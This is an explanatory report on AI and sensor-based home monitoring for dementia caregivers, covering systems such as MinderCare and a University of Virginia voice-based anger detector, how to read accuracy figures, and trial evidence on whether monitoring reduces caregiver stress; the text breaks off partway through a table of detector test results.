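# In-home AI monitoring for dementia caregivers: what to check before deployment

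## What does a home monitoring system for dementia care do, and whom does it monitor?

A home monitoring system for dementia care consists of sensors in a private home, software that interprets their signals, and the alerts or advice that the software sends to someone who can act on them. The sensors can range from a simple switch on the front door to a more revealing microphone in the living room. Many current systems use machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples of an event, such as an argument or a restless night, so that it can recognise new ones. This model is the detector, and the message it triggers is an alert.

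Dementia is a progressive loss of mental abilities, most often caused by Alzheimer's disease. More than 55 million people worldwide have dementia, according to *Listening for Alzheimer's clues*, a study of speech-based screening. Besides memory loss, *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) lists failing executive function (the ability to plan and carry out a task), difficulty with language, trouble finding one's way, and changes in behaviour. About 60% of people with dementia wander (Serban, Horrocks and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring night‐time safety in households with dementia using ambient sensing technologies*), and wandering at night is especially dangerous.

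Most of the resulting work falls to caregivers, meaning relatives or friends who look after the person without pay. *A Taxonomy of Mental Health and Technology Needs for Alzheimer's and Dementia* (Wang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 11 million Americans gave 18 billion hours of such care in 2023, or roughly 31 hours a week each. Seven in ten working-age caregivers also hold a regular job, according to Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia*. A caregiver who lives with the person may be needed at any hour, because someone who may wander, fall or leave a pan on the stove needs constant supervision, and someone who gets up at night wakes the caregiver too. Wang and colleagues found that shouting and physical aggression caused particular distress, and they cite analyses in which a third of dementia caregivers met the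 criteria for major depression. Repetition can also be a strain. "It's the same five questions," said one caregiver quoted in *Smarthealth technology study protocol to improve relationships between older adults with dementia* (Rose, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), describing a struggle that lasted all day.

To address this strain, a monitoring system can track the person with dementia, so that the caregiver can go to work, leave the room or sleep. It can also track the caregiver, to catch anger or strain early enough to act. Rose and colleagues observe that most in-home systems follow the patient's behaviour and that researchers have neglected the relationship between the two people. They argue that it deserves attention because earlier family research found that a good relationship eases the stress of the illness and a distressed one worsens it.

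### Activity sensors: the Minder homes

The UK Dementia Research Institute developed a home monitoring platform called Minder. MinderCare, a service within the UK's National Health Service, now uses it for people living at home with confirmed or suspected dementia. Staff install movement sensors, door sensors, smart plugs that detect when a kettle or other appliance is used, and a mat under the mattress that measures movement, breathing and heart rate. A hub sends the readings over the internet. Installation usually takes less than two hours, according to the service's entry in the trial registry ISRCTN (2025), and participants can choose fewer devices, or only the sleep mat. None of the devices records sound or video (Andrews, *Innovative home monitoring service aims to improve care for people with dementia*).

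A single reading from such a sensor means little. If somebody walks into the kitchen at three in the morning, the event matters only if it is unusual for that household. One solution is to compare each home with its own past, and Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, show how this works. They took 32,896 person-days of data from 63 people in the earlier Minder research study and computed each person's average and standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) for every measure. They then expressed each week as a distance from that baseline:

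z = (this week's value − the person's average) ÷ the person's standard deviation

Suppose a home usually produces 40 movement readings a night, with a standard deviation of 10. A week that averages 70 readings a night has a score of (70 − 40) ÷ 10 = 3, which is a large departure. A week that averages 45 has a score of 0.5, which is ordinary variation.

Staff also contacted caregivers or participants every week and noted whether the participant had been agitated, meaning restless, irritable, resistant to care or aggressive. The researchers used the resulting 512 labelled weeks to train a model that estimates the probability of agitation from sleep, activity, light and temperature.

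Of the 63 people, 49 lived with carers, and a motion sensor cannot tell two residents apart. Bafaloukou and colleagues assumed that the carers were generally healthy and kept stable routines, so that comparison with the household's baseline would cancel out their movements. That assumption is generous, because carers often have broken sleep and a carer's own flu changes the same measurements.

Some alerts use fixed rules and do not need a learned routine. Serban and colleagues wrote such rules for night-time safety, based on the order in which doors open and people move. A front door that opens at two in the morning, followed by stillness indoors, suggests that someone has gone out. Over 365 nights in 94 households, the rules produced 200 alerts, all in 33 of the homes. The average time outside was 2 hours and 40 minutes.

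Whether the caregiver can rest depends on what happens after an alert. In MinderCare, alerts go to a monitoring team, which rules out technical faults, and then to a clinical team, which may telephone the participant or caregiver, give advice or contact other services. LifeArc's *MinderCare*, a page by the charity that funds the service, lists the changes the team looks for: disturbed sleep, a shift in heart or breathing rate that may indicate infection, a lack of movement that could mean a fall, and departures from the house late at night. However, the team reviews the data daily, and the registry entry states that MinderCare is not a real-time emergency response service. A caregiver who wants to be woken if the front door opens at night needs a different or additional arrangement.

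### Voice: the UVA system

Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA), Ohio State University and the University of Tennessee built a system that detects anger and verbal conflict in the home and sends the caregiver a suggestion for calming down. In *Integrating Voice-Based Machine Learning Technology into Complex Home Environments*, Gao, Jabbour and colleagues (2022) describe the use of the system, which they give the placeholder name "XYZ", in six homes for four months each. They reason, in part, that people often fail to notice their own anger, so an outside prompt may help them manage it.

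The household chooses one or more shared rooms for a microphone, a laptop and a network router, and the caregiver receives a smartphone. From then on, the system processes all sound in the same sequence of steps.

1. The microphone picks up sound continuously, and the software cuts the stream into clips of 5 seconds. Earlier research had found this long enough to indicate a speaker's emotion.
2. Voice activity detection discards clips that contain no human voice. The team used Google's speech recognition, a transcription service that returns text when a clip contains speech and an error when it does not. Footsteps and clattering dishes drop out at this point, but a newsreader on television does not.
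3. Speaker identification compares the voice with those of the caregiver and the person with dementia, which the system has on file. It discards clips from anyone else, including visitors and television actors. The model, WavLM, comes from Microsoft.
4. The remaining clips go to two detectors in parallel. An off-the-shelf model from the SpeechBrain project classifies emotion, and a model of the team's own classifies conflict. Both work from prosody, that is the tone, pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech as distinct from the words.
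5. If either detector fires, a recommender decides whether to send a tip and which one. The tip then arrives on the caregiver's phone.

Each step can use only the audio that the previous step passes on. If the caregiver speaks while a quarrel plays on television, speaker identification may correctly keep the clip, but the television then distorts the emotion reading. Prosody is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues give the example of people yelling across the house to ask what is for dinner, which a typical emotion detector would classify as anger. The team found no existing model that detected conflict from sound alone, so they trained one on home recordings of 19 couples, with household noise added.

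The recommender uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries different options, records how well each one works in given circumstances, and gradually favours the successful ones. *A Monitoring, Modeling, and Interactive Recommendation System for in-home Caregivers* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version. The circumstances included the time of day and the sounds detected, and the measure of success was the caregiver's feedback. A caregiver who reported that a suggestion had not helped would rarely see it again. By the 2022 deployments, the tips fell into four groups: breathing exercises, taking a break from the interaction, mindfulness, and enjoyable activities. Caregivers asked for more specific suggestions in the last group, so the team let each one supply a personal list of activities for the messages to suggest, such as playing with the family cat.

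The system also sends caregivers daily encouragement, whether or not an outburst has occurred. Rose and colleagues added these messages because, in focus groups before the study, some caregivers wanted reassurance as well as instructions. In the background, one component stores the audio files, detections and responses in the cloud, and another restarts any part that crashes and emails the developers.

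The caregiver receives the advice, but the microphone picks up both members of the dyad (the caregiver and the person with dementia). Speaker identification deliberately keeps both voices because an argument involves both people.

### What each type of sensor can detect

The choice of sensor sets a limit on what any software can find out. The table compares the main types.

| Sensor | What it registers | What it can help detect | What it misses |
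|---|---|---|---|
| Door contact | A door opening or closing | Leaving home at night, a door left open | Who went through |
| Infrared motion sensor | Movement in a room | Changes in routine, long inactivity after a possible fall | Which person moved |
| Mat under the mattress | Movement, breathing, heart rate | Broken sleep, possible infection | Everything outside the bed |
| Radar | Movement, breathing and heart rate at a distance, even in the dark | Disturbed sleep, early signs of illness | Words and tone of voice |
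| Depth camera | A silhouette | Changes in walking that raise the risk of a fall | Speech, and rooms out of view |
| Ordinary camera | A full image | Falls, daily activities | Rooms out of view |
| Microphone | Speech and other sound | Anger, arguments, changes in speech | A silent fall or a quiet exit |
| Wearable | Movement, pulse, skin response, sometimes location | Agitation, falls, wandering outside the home | Everything, once the person takes it off |

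The main division is between wearables and ambient sensors, which sit in the room. A wearable belongs to one person, so it is clear whose pulse it measures, and a location tracker also works outside the home. However, somebody has to charge a wearable, and the person has to keep it on. Kadem and colleagues, who reviewed 48 studies, consider wearables better suited to early dementia and ambient sensors to advanced dementia, when people forget, remove or resist devices. Ambient sensors work without the person doing anything, but in a shared room they mix everyone's data together. The sleep mat partly avoids this because it lies under one side of the bed.

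Sensors can also go on objects. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* describes a plan to put contact sensors on medication boxes and proximity sensors on keys and wallets, and to infer from their data what people were doing. These sensors detect activity only indirectly, so an open pill box does not prove that anyone swallowed a pill.

### The people affected

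A home monitoring system most affects the person with dementia and their caregiver, whichever of the two it is meant to monitor. In the Minder research study, 71 of 127 participants lived with someone else, and the sensors in those homes recorded both people's activity.

A home system also monitors bystanders, the visitors and paid care workers who did not choose it. A home aide who arrives every morning at eight becomes part of the household's "normal" pattern, and the system may mistake a replacement's arrival at ten for a change in the patient. The UVA team planned for visitors by filtering out unregistered voices and letting the household turn the system off. The microphone still picks up a visitor's voice before the software can discard it.

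The system also affects people outside the home. Relatives who live elsewhere may be the ones who want it, and they sometimes read its output. In the studies that *Enhancing Enrollment and Adherence in Long-Term Wearable Research on Dementia* reviews, location tracking let caregivers who were away follow a person's movements, and gave some of them peace of mind. Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, notes that such devices also appeal to home care agencies short of resources. Staff at the company, university or health service that runs the system may see the data, repair the equipment and decide which alerts deserve a phone call. In Minder's pilot phase, a clinical team of four supported around 100 homes, according to the UK DRI's *Minder* page.

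### Reading an accuracy figure

Developers describe their detectors with several measures, and the same detector can look good on one and poor on another. For example, suppose a detector runs for 100 evenings in one home, and there is an argument on 10 of them. The detector fires on 14 evenings, 8 with an argument and 6 without.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
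- Specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly leaves alone: 84 of 90, or 93%.
- Precision is the share of detections that are real events: 8 of 14, or 57%.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2 × (precision × sensitivity) ÷ (precision + sensitivity). Here it is 67%.

Accuracy, the share of evenings classified correctly, is 92%, but a detector that never fires would be useless and still score 90%.

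Bafaloukou and colleagues report a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 75% for weekly agitation, so their model missed nearly three in ten agitated weeks and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the calm ones. Serban and colleagues confirmed 91.2% of their night-time alerts as real departures from the house. This figure is the system's precision, so it doesn't show how many departures produced no alert. Gao and colleagues mostly give F1 scores, which don't show the balance between missed events and false alerts. A family would quickly notice the difference between a detector that catches every argument but is wrong in half its alerts and one that is never wrong when it fires but misses half the arguments, yet both have an F1 score of 67%.

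### In use and on trial in 2026

MinderCare is among the more developed research programmes. By September 2026 it had enrolled 132 people, of whom 103 were still using the system (Jeyasingh-Jacob, Tecilla and colleagues, *MinderCare*, 2026). The other 29 had withdrawn, mainly because they had died or moved into a care home. The team plans to close its database for analysis in early 2027 and has secured funding to continue beyond 2026. The study's main measures are the performance of the algorithms and the number of days that participants spend alive and out of hospital. It compares participants with similar patients from health records, so hidden differences between the groups are more likely than in a randomised trial.

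Two related projects extend what the UK DRI's homes can measure. Imperial College London is adding wall-mounted radar to 30 MinderCare homes in 2026 and 2027, for about six months each, and will check its readings against bed sensors and recorded illnesses. Serban (2026) describes an automated service that talks with participants and analyses their speech for signs of cognitive decline. It is also meant to spare staff some routine calls. Recruitment began in late August 2026.

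In the United States, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested Sense4Safety, which uses depth sensors to track how people walk, in the homes of 75 older adults with mild cognitive impairment. All of them lived alone, so the researchers seldom had to work out whose steps the sensor had measured. The UVA voice system was installed in 11 homes. Williamson reports, in an account for UVA's engineering school, that the team learned to mail the equipment in a box and that caregivers with no technical training set it up in about an hour. The project has since ended, its lead investigator, John Stankovic, has retired, and any further development depends on former colleagues or outsiders taking it up.

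Outside research, some care services already use sensors for a narrower task. *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, an evaluation of three sites, found that staff used them mainly to judge how independent and safe a person was at home, which was hard to establish in a single visit. Consumers can also buy devices directly. Kiplinger's November 2026 guide, *AI Apps and Tools for Older Adults at Home*, covers products ranging from wearables that detect falls to AI companions. Newer designs combine a companion with a monitor. In *AI Caretaker*, a device talks with the person with dementia, a large language model in the cloud writes the replies and classifies what the person has said, and the caregiver follows the results on a web dashboard.

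## Does monitoring reduce caregivers' stress?

Trials so far provide limited evidence that monitoring helps caregivers worry less, sleep better or feel able to leave the house, which are common reasons for families to accept it. The largest randomised trial, which also followed caregivers for the longest, found no effect on their stress. Two trials of a commercial system, run by university researchers with the company that makes it, found that it reduced caregivers' anxiety for a time and partly protected their sleep.

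Researchers usually measure caregivers' stress with questionnaires. The Zarit Burden Interview, for example, has 22 questions about the strain of caregiving and gives a score from 0 to 88. Other scales cover depression, anxiety and sleep. Two short ones measure role overload (having more to do than one can manage) and role captivity (feeling trapped as a caregiver).

### Burden and depression

*Remote activity monitoring for family caregivers of persons living with dementia* (Gaugler, Zmora and colleagues, 2021) followed 179 caregivers for 18 months. The researchers gave 88 of them sensors for places such as the bed, the refrigerator door and the front door. Software learned the relative's usual activity and alerted the caregiver by phone or email when it changed. Caregivers could choose which changes triggered an alert, such as a long stay in the bathroom. The other 91 had no sensors and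 received a monthly telephone call from research staff.

Depression and role captivity rose slightly across the whole sample, as one would expect while dementia progresses. The sensors had no detectable effect on how quickly role overload (p = .90), role captivity (p = .37) or depression (p = .62) changed. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the system had no effect, and researchers usually count values below .05 as evidence of an effect. The team had also expected caregivers to gain confidence and a sense of competence, but those two scores varied too little over the 18 months for the same analysis, so the trial is weaker evidence about confidence than about depression. The team also collected Zarit scores, but the paper gives no estimate of the system's effect on them.

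Caregivers who reviewed the system at 18 months still liked it. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.23 for the helpfulness of the alerts and 4.00 for recommending the system to someone in their position. Only 42 of the 88 completed that review, and people who had given up on the system were probably less likely to. Stress scores did not change despite these ratings, so caregivers' satisfaction with the system is not proof that it reduced their stress.

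In the largest trial, ATTILA, researchers in England recruited 495 people with dementia between 2013 and 2016 and assessed what equipment each of them needed. They then randomly assigned each person to receive either the full range of suitable devices, with response services, or at most a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm, a key safe and a pendant alarm. The full packages included simple items such as electronic reminders as well as remote sensors. ATTILA is therefore more a test of telecare, which links home alarms and sensors to people who can respond, than of machine learning.

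*The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being* (Davies, Brini and colleagues, 2020) compared caregivers in the two groups over the first 24 weeks.

| Measure (range of scores) | Full package: start, then 24 weeks | Basic package: start, then 24 weeks | Likely effect of the full package at 24 weeks (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden (0–88) | 29.3, 29.7 | 29.6, 30.0 | From 4.3 points lower to 3.7 higher |
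| Depression (0–30) | 8.7, 9.3 | 9.6, 9.7 | From 2.0 points lower to 1.3 higher |
| Anxiety (20–80) | 39.7, 41.2 | 40.3, 40.1 | From 2.6 points lower to 4.8 higher |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Davies and colleagues also looked separately at caregivers who lived with the person with dementia and at spouses and partners, and found no effect in either group. The intervals in the last column are consistent with a small benefit, but they make a large average one unlikely.

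Davies and colleagues suggest that these caregivers may not have been distressed enough at the start to show an improvement. That fits burden, which was mild to moderate, and depression, which was just below the clinical threshold of 10. It fits anxiety less well, because the average score was already about 40, above the normal range of 34 to 36. A more serious limit is that the researchers analysed no data from after week 24, so they would have missed a benefit that took a year to appear. They left out the later data because about half the caregivers were gone by week 104, either because the person they looked after had died or moved into care or because they had dropped out.

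### Moves into care homes

ATTILA's main clinical question was whether more technology would keep people out of care homes for longer. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports that 200 of the 495 participants moved into care during the study. People with the full package moved at a rate 16% lower than the others (hazard ratio 0.84). However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one (p = .20).

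The result looked more promising before the researchers adjusted for how well people managed daily activities, with a hazard ratio of 0.75 (p = .054). They adjusted because the full-package group happened to be more able at the start, and more able people stay at home longer. The adjustment removed about a third of the apparent benefit.

The reasons for moving also differed between the groups, although the numbers are small. Fewer people with the full package moved because they could no longer manage everyday activities (14, against 29 with the basic package) or because they wandered (5 against 13). More of them moved because of safety concerns (12 against 4), the problem the equipment should have eased. Howard and colleagues suggest that more equipment may make families more aware of danger. If so, more equipment could raise or lower a caregiver's stress, since a record of every night-time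 trip to the kitchen can reassure one person and alarm another.

People with dementia who had the full package also rated their own quality of life lower, which amounted to 0.105 fewer quality-adjusted life years over two years (p = .037), where one year in full health counts as 1. This is only weak evidence of harm, because ratings that others gave on their behalf showed no such difference and many participants' own ratings were missing. It is still a reason to ask the person with dementia, as well as the caregiver, whether life has improved.

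### Anxiety and sleep

The most favourable results come from People Power Caregiver, a commercial system that learns a household's routine from sensors and texts the caregiver about worrying changes. Levenson, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating In-home Assistive Technology for Dementia Caregivers*, tested it in 63 homes for nine months. Technicians installed the same night lights and motion, door, temperature and water-leak sensors in every home, then switched on every alert in 34 homes and only the water-leak alerts in the other 29. Both groups also received the same instructions, which makes this a demanding test of the additional alerts.

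At six months, caregivers with all the alerts had an average anxiety score of 7.3 out of 63, against 11.1 in the comparison group (p = .013). Anxiety scores did not differ significantly at three months (p = .44), at nine months (p = .32), or across all three assessments together (p = .068). Depression did not differ between the groups at any point.

The two groups were not well matched at the start. Caregivers with all the alerts had an average anxiety score of 8.1 before the trial, compared with 11.8 for the others. That gap was almost as wide as the one at six months. About a third of the caregivers with all the alerts were men, compared with a tenth of the others. Levenson and colleagues adjusted for both differences, but the adjustment is imprecise with about 30 people in each group. They had planned to recruit 80 pairs of caregivers and people with dementia, but stopped early because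 COVID-19 restrictions prevented home installations.

They also found that anxiety fell more between three and six months among caregivers who received more messages from the system (p = .039), and they took this as a sign that a larger "dose" helped. But there are other explanations. Households may receive more messages because they keep their sensors working, or because the caregiver has the time and confidence to use the system.

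In the conference abstract *In-Home Assistive Technology Protects Dementia Caregivers From Worsening Sleep Efficiency*, Scheffer, Levan and colleagues (2024) pooled sleep data from 162 caregivers in this trial and a later one. Caregivers estimated their own sleep at the start, at three months and at six months. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, worsened in the comparison groups relative to the groups with the working system (p = .038). The pattern for hours of sleep was similar but not significant (p = .105). The abstract does not give the results in minutes, so it is hard to judge how much better anyone slept.

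*Evaluating In-Home Assistive Technology for Dementia Caregivers* (Chen, Scheffer and colleagues, 2024) summarizes both trials and reports the sleep benefit in both, but the reduction in anxiety only in the earlier one. In the later trial, which lasted six months, caregivers installed the equipment themselves with remote help. Across the two trials, 235 caregivers finished, but the sleep analysis included only 162, and neither abstract explains the difference.

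Staff of Care Daily, the company behind the system, co-authored all three publications. The US National Institute on Aging funded the system's development and supported the nine-month trial, and the lead researcher was a university psychologist. No independent group has yet repeated the findings.

### Reactions to conflict

The UVA voice system targets a more specific kind of stress, the caregiver's anger during difficult interactions, and the evidence for it is much thinner. Eleven caregivers took part for four months, and ten finished. *Effects of Smarthealth Intervention on Dementia Caregivers’ Reactions and Emotions* (Ko, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared their answers before and after. Caregivers' reactions to their relatives' disruptive symptoms changed (p = .006), as did their impression of how often those symptoms occurred (p = .026). The other emotional measures did not change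 significantly. The abstract doesn't give the size or direction of either change, though Ko and colleagues consider the results promising.

Even if both changes were improvements, the study had no control group to show that the system caused them. It admitted only caregivers who scored above a set level on a checklist of memory and behaviour problems. People chosen for a high score tend to score lower the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. The caregivers also answered regular mood surveys, received encouraging messages and had contact with research staff. Any of these could have changed how they reacted, so the pilot cannot show whether the microphone and the detectors contributed anything.

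In *Feasibility and Acceptability of the Smarthealth Intervention for Dementia Caregivers* (2025), Ko, Rose and colleagues interviewed the ten caregivers who finished. Several said they had become more aware of their own emotions and their need for rest. One described letting things go instead of getting angry, and another used the breathing exercise in spare moments. Others found the system to be one more task, or complained that its messages arrived at the worst moments. Estimates of its accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%. One woman thought its suggestions seemed less helpful over time because she had got used to them, which is a reason to be careful with results from the first few months.

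### Missing results and recent trials

The Swedish TECH@HOME trial should have added a good deal to this evidence. Malmgren Fänge, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *The TECH@HOME study, a technological intervention to reduce caregiver burden*, planned to recruit 320 people with dementia and their caregivers and compare a year of home sensors with usual care. The main outcome was how many hours a week caregivers spent giving care, which is closer to what sensors might change than a general burden score.

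ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry for *Technologies to Reduce Caregiver Burden for Informal Caregivers of People With Dementia* lists the trial as completed with 90 participants and shows no results. *Self-reported symptoms of depression and anxiety among informal caregivers* uses the trial's baseline data to compare Swedish and Italian caregivers, but no paper on the trial's outcomes appears to have been published. Trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published, so published results tend to look better than the results of all trials combined.

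The newest large trial, reported in *Burden and care time for dementia caregivers in the LIVE@Home.Path trial* (Berge, Angeles and colleagues, 2025), tested a broader package of support with 280 Norwegian pairs of people with dementia and their caregivers. In this stepped-wedge trial, groups started receiving support at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. A municipal coordinator arranged learning, innovation, volunteer services and help with making decisions. According to the University of Bergen's *Main paper in the LIVE@Home.Path trial now published*, the package had no effect on the main outcome, which covered caregiver burden and the use of resources. Caregivers' overall impression of change did improve, particularly in connection with the coordinator.

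In another study, *Effect of a Smart Clothes–Assisted Care System for Persons Living With Dementia*, published in December 2025, people with dementia wore a sensor vest day and night for six months. Home care nurses monitored the data and advised caregivers on how to anticipate the person's needs. The researchers did not randomise the groups, and everyone knew who had the vest, so differences between the families could account for differences in the outcome.

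There is no recent meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many trials) of whether home monitoring reduces caregivers' stress. The nearest, cited in Wang and colleagues' 2026 review, covers telehealth, or support delivered at a distance. It found that burden and depression fell by about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which would be about 2 points on a burden scale with a standard deviation of 15 points.

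### Why the results differ

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, a trial needs about 700 caregivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. ATTILA had about 250 in each group, Gaugler and colleagues about 90, and Levenson and colleagues about 30. A trial with 30 in each group can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for any form of caregiver support. Small trials therefore tend to miss modest benefits, and when they find a significant effect, their estimate of its size is often too large.

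Researchers who test many outcomes will also find some differences by chance. If a system does nothing and they run six independent tests at the .05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Levenson and colleagues measured two outcomes at three points in time, which makes six tests. The strictest common correction divides .05 by the number of tests. The six-month anxiety result (p = .013) does not meet the resulting threshold of .008 for six tests, but it would meet the threshold of .017 for the three anxiety comparisons alone. The result is suggestive, and its strength depends on how many tests one counts.

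Most caregivers also knew whether they had the system. Someone who has had it installed and hopes for relief may report less anxiety even if the sensors don't help. This was a particular risk in the later People Power trial, where the comparison group was on a waiting list. This bias usually makes a new system look better than it is, so it weakens the favourable results but cannot easily explain why Gaugler and colleagues and the ATTILA researchers found no benefit.

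The comparison groups also received different help. The Gaugler trial's comparison group had a monthly check-in call, which may itself have been a comfort. ATTILA's basic package could include a pendant alarm, and Howard and colleagues acknowledge that basic alarms may already prevent some harm. Both trials measured what extra equipment adds to a modest level of help, and a family with no help might gain more.

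Whether the sensors are useful depends on the stage and type of dementia. In ATTILA, 72% of participants had a low risk of wandering at the start. One caregiver in the Gaugler trial said the sensors were unhelpful because of how the man's illness had progressed: "He's not a wanderer." For another, whose mother needed daily visits, the alerts became the most useful part of the system as the disease advanced. Household circumstances also changed. One woman lost her job and was at home almost all the time, and others had relatives move in. An 18-month average combines periods when a family needed the system with periods when it did not.

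Even when monitoring could help with a family's problem, the equipment may be unsuitable or may not work. In ATTILA, the installed devices matched people's assessed needs only moderately. Families in the Gaugler trial often failed to report malfunctions, and Chen and colleagues mention invalid sensor data. Levenson and colleagues did not record whether the system's alerts were correct, so they could not test whether caregivers with more accurate alerts felt less anxious. Without that information, a null result could mean either that monitoring does not help or that the homes were not properly monitored.

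### Who took part

Most of these studies relied on volunteers. Gaugler and colleagues recruited partly from a university register of caregivers who had agreed to hear about research. Levenson and colleagues required participants to have home internet and an iPhone. The UVA team contacted 201 caregivers, of whom ten finished the study. Privacy was one common reason for declining.

Favourable reports often come from even more selective groups. Anderson, Bankole and colleagues (2021), in *Dementia Caregiver Experiences and Recommendations*, interviewed ten people who had used a system that detects agitation with room sensors and smartwatches. The interviewees' comments were generally positive, but the study had no comparison group, and they were former participants who had agreed to come back, most of them after more than a year.

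| Study | Average age of caregivers | Women | Ethnicity | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaugler and colleagues | 63 | 79% | 97% non-Hispanic white | 65% college graduates |
| Levenson and colleagues | 64 | 78% | 76% non-Hispanic white or European American | 70% with at least a four-year degree |
| Ko and colleagues (interviews) | 62 | 70% | 80% non-Hispanic white | All educated beyond high school |
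| Anderson and colleagues | 66 | 80% | All white | 60% with a bachelor's degree |

These caregivers were better educated and more likely to be white than American dementia caregivers as a whole, and about a third of those in the Levenson trial had a household income of at least $100,000. People who are comfortable with technology should benefit more from a system than others, which makes the favourable findings harder to generalise. But people with money and education may already have other help, and so have less to gain.

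### Could it help some caregivers?

Some evidence that monitoring helps some caregivers comes from cases in which it replaced a particular task. A daughter in the People Power trial had been running up and down stairs whenever her father made a noise. With the system, she could check the app and go back to sleep, and she said that it "gave me back my peace of mind." In the Gaugler trial, a man used the sensor record to persuade a doctor to treat his relative's poor sleep, and another caregiver could see that a new medication was working. One woman took time to trust the system. At first she stayed logged in at night to watch the sensor readings, which was extra work, and only later relied on the alerts to wake her.

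It also makes sense that anxiety and broken sleep improved, since an alert system can affect them fairly directly. A burden score partly reflects grief, money worries and family conflict, which a door sensor cannot change. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that, across the field, a single measure of "burden" hides which needs a technology has met. On this view, the large trials measured too broad an outcome in too mixed a group.

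Sceptics can reply that this account is easier to construct after the results than to confirm in advance. Gaugler and colleagues tried to confirm it. Six months into their research, caregivers whose relatives had milder impairment or trouble finding their way around the home seemed to gain competence or confidence. In the full 18-month trial, the system's effect on caregivers' overload, feelings of captivity or depression did not depend on whether their relatives had trouble finding their way, and the scores for competence and confidence varied too little to test again. Davies and colleagues thought live-in caregivers might benefit more, but found no effect among them either. Anxiety, which an alert system should affect most directly, did not improve in ATTILA or, apparently, in the later People Power trial.

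The personal accounts also come mainly from people who kept using the system, and they cannot show how the same people would have felt without it. The daughter on the stairs said she was a brand-new caregiver at the time, so she might have settled into a routine anyway.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can identify in advance which caregivers will benefit. A better trial would recruit and randomise only caregivers with one specific problem, such as getting up several times a night to check on a relative. It would measure their sleep with a device as well as a questionnaire, and record whether each alert was correct and whether the equipment was working. Gaugler and colleagues propose randomising caregivers a second time once they are comfortable with the technology, so that early difficulties do not hide a later benefit.

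Such a trial should also measure the effect of the sensors separately from that of the staff who support families. Gaugler and colleagues concluded that families need continuing professional help to adapt a system as their needs change, and the Norwegian caregivers' improved outlook was linked to their coordinator. If the benefit comes from human contact, a family that buys only the sensors may be buying the less useful part. MinderCare has a clinical team, but it will not answer this question because caregivers' stress is not among its main measures.

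## Does the detector still work in a real home?

The trials of home monitoring give little information about whether the alerts were correct. Developers publish accuracy figures, but many come from clear recordings or healthy volunteers in a laboratory. Detectors vary in how much of that accuracy they keep in real homes. In the UVA voice system, the software that separates speech from other sounds worked about as well in six homes as it had in testing, but the conflict detector's F1 score fell from 93.1% in testing to between 63.4% and 90.1% in the homes.

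### Why homes are harder than laboratories

A machine-learning model works best on data that resemble its training examples, and recordings from a living room rarely do. In open space, the level of speech drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance to the microphone doubles. Indoors, echoes off walls and furniture also reach the microphone slightly late, so one syllable runs into the next. Running water, dishes and footsteps cover parts of what people say. Television is worse because it adds more speech.

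These changes affect the features an anger detector depends on. Angry speech tends to be louder and faster, but a calm person beside the microphone can produce a stronger signal than an angry person in the next room. Software can even out a recording's volume, but it cannot recover a quiet sentence that a running tap has drowned out.

Some residents also make detection harder by speaking very softly or by moving the equipment somewhere less in the way.

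### How the UVA team tested its models

Gao and colleagues tried to anticipate these conditions by testing candidate models, before installing anything, on recordings they had degraded to resemble a home. They rejected the models that failed. After the four-month deployments, people listened to and labelled a sample of clips from each home, and the team compared the labels with the models' output.

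The system first detects whether a clip contains speech. Five published methods had accuracies between 11.7% and 66.2% on a standard collection of speech mixed with noise from places such as streets and airports, so the team tested Google's speech recognition on their own recordings. One person spoke beside a microphone for five minutes, pausing on purpose, and the team cut the recording into 60 clips. They then made three altered copies of each clip: one quieter and mixed with household noise, one with artificial echo, and one with all of these changes. Google's software classified 230 of the 240 clips correctly.

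The team lowered the volume by up to 12 decibels. In open space, a 12-decibel drop is equivalent to moving four times as far from the microphone, for example from 50 centimetres to 2 metres. Many conversations at home take place more than 2 metres from the microphone.

For speaker identification, the team recorded two people and prepared 112 clips, half clean and half degraded. This time the added noise included television. Microsoft's WavLM reached an F1 score of 85.7% for one speaker and 92.8% for the other. The team rejected a competing model that reached 79.3% and 71.2%. They had already ruled out a Google product because it required them to state the maximum number of speakers in a clip, which can't be known when the television is on.

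Gao and colleagues tested the emotion detector less directly. They compared the published accuracies of several models, which ranged from 41.2% to 78.7%, and chose the model with the highest figure, which came from the SpeechBrain project. Its accuracy was measured on IEMOCAP, a collection of largely acted conversations between healthy people. They did not run the model on their own degraded clips, reasoning that IEMOCAP already included echo, distance and background noise because its makers had recorded people in a furnished room and away from the microphone. The published figures also came from different datasets, so the chosen model could have come first partly because its dataset was easier.

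The team trained its own conflict detector on 3,072 clips from the 19 couples' home recordings and tested it on another 1,009. These recordings already contained some echo and distant speech.

| Step | Test before deployment | Score in that test | Score in the six homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting speech | 240 clips of one speaker | 95.8% accuracy | 94.0% to 100% accuracy |
| Identifying the speaker | 112 clips of two speakers | F1 of 85.7% and 92.8% | F1 of 89.2% to 97.4% for caregivers, 91.6% to 98.3% for people with dementia |
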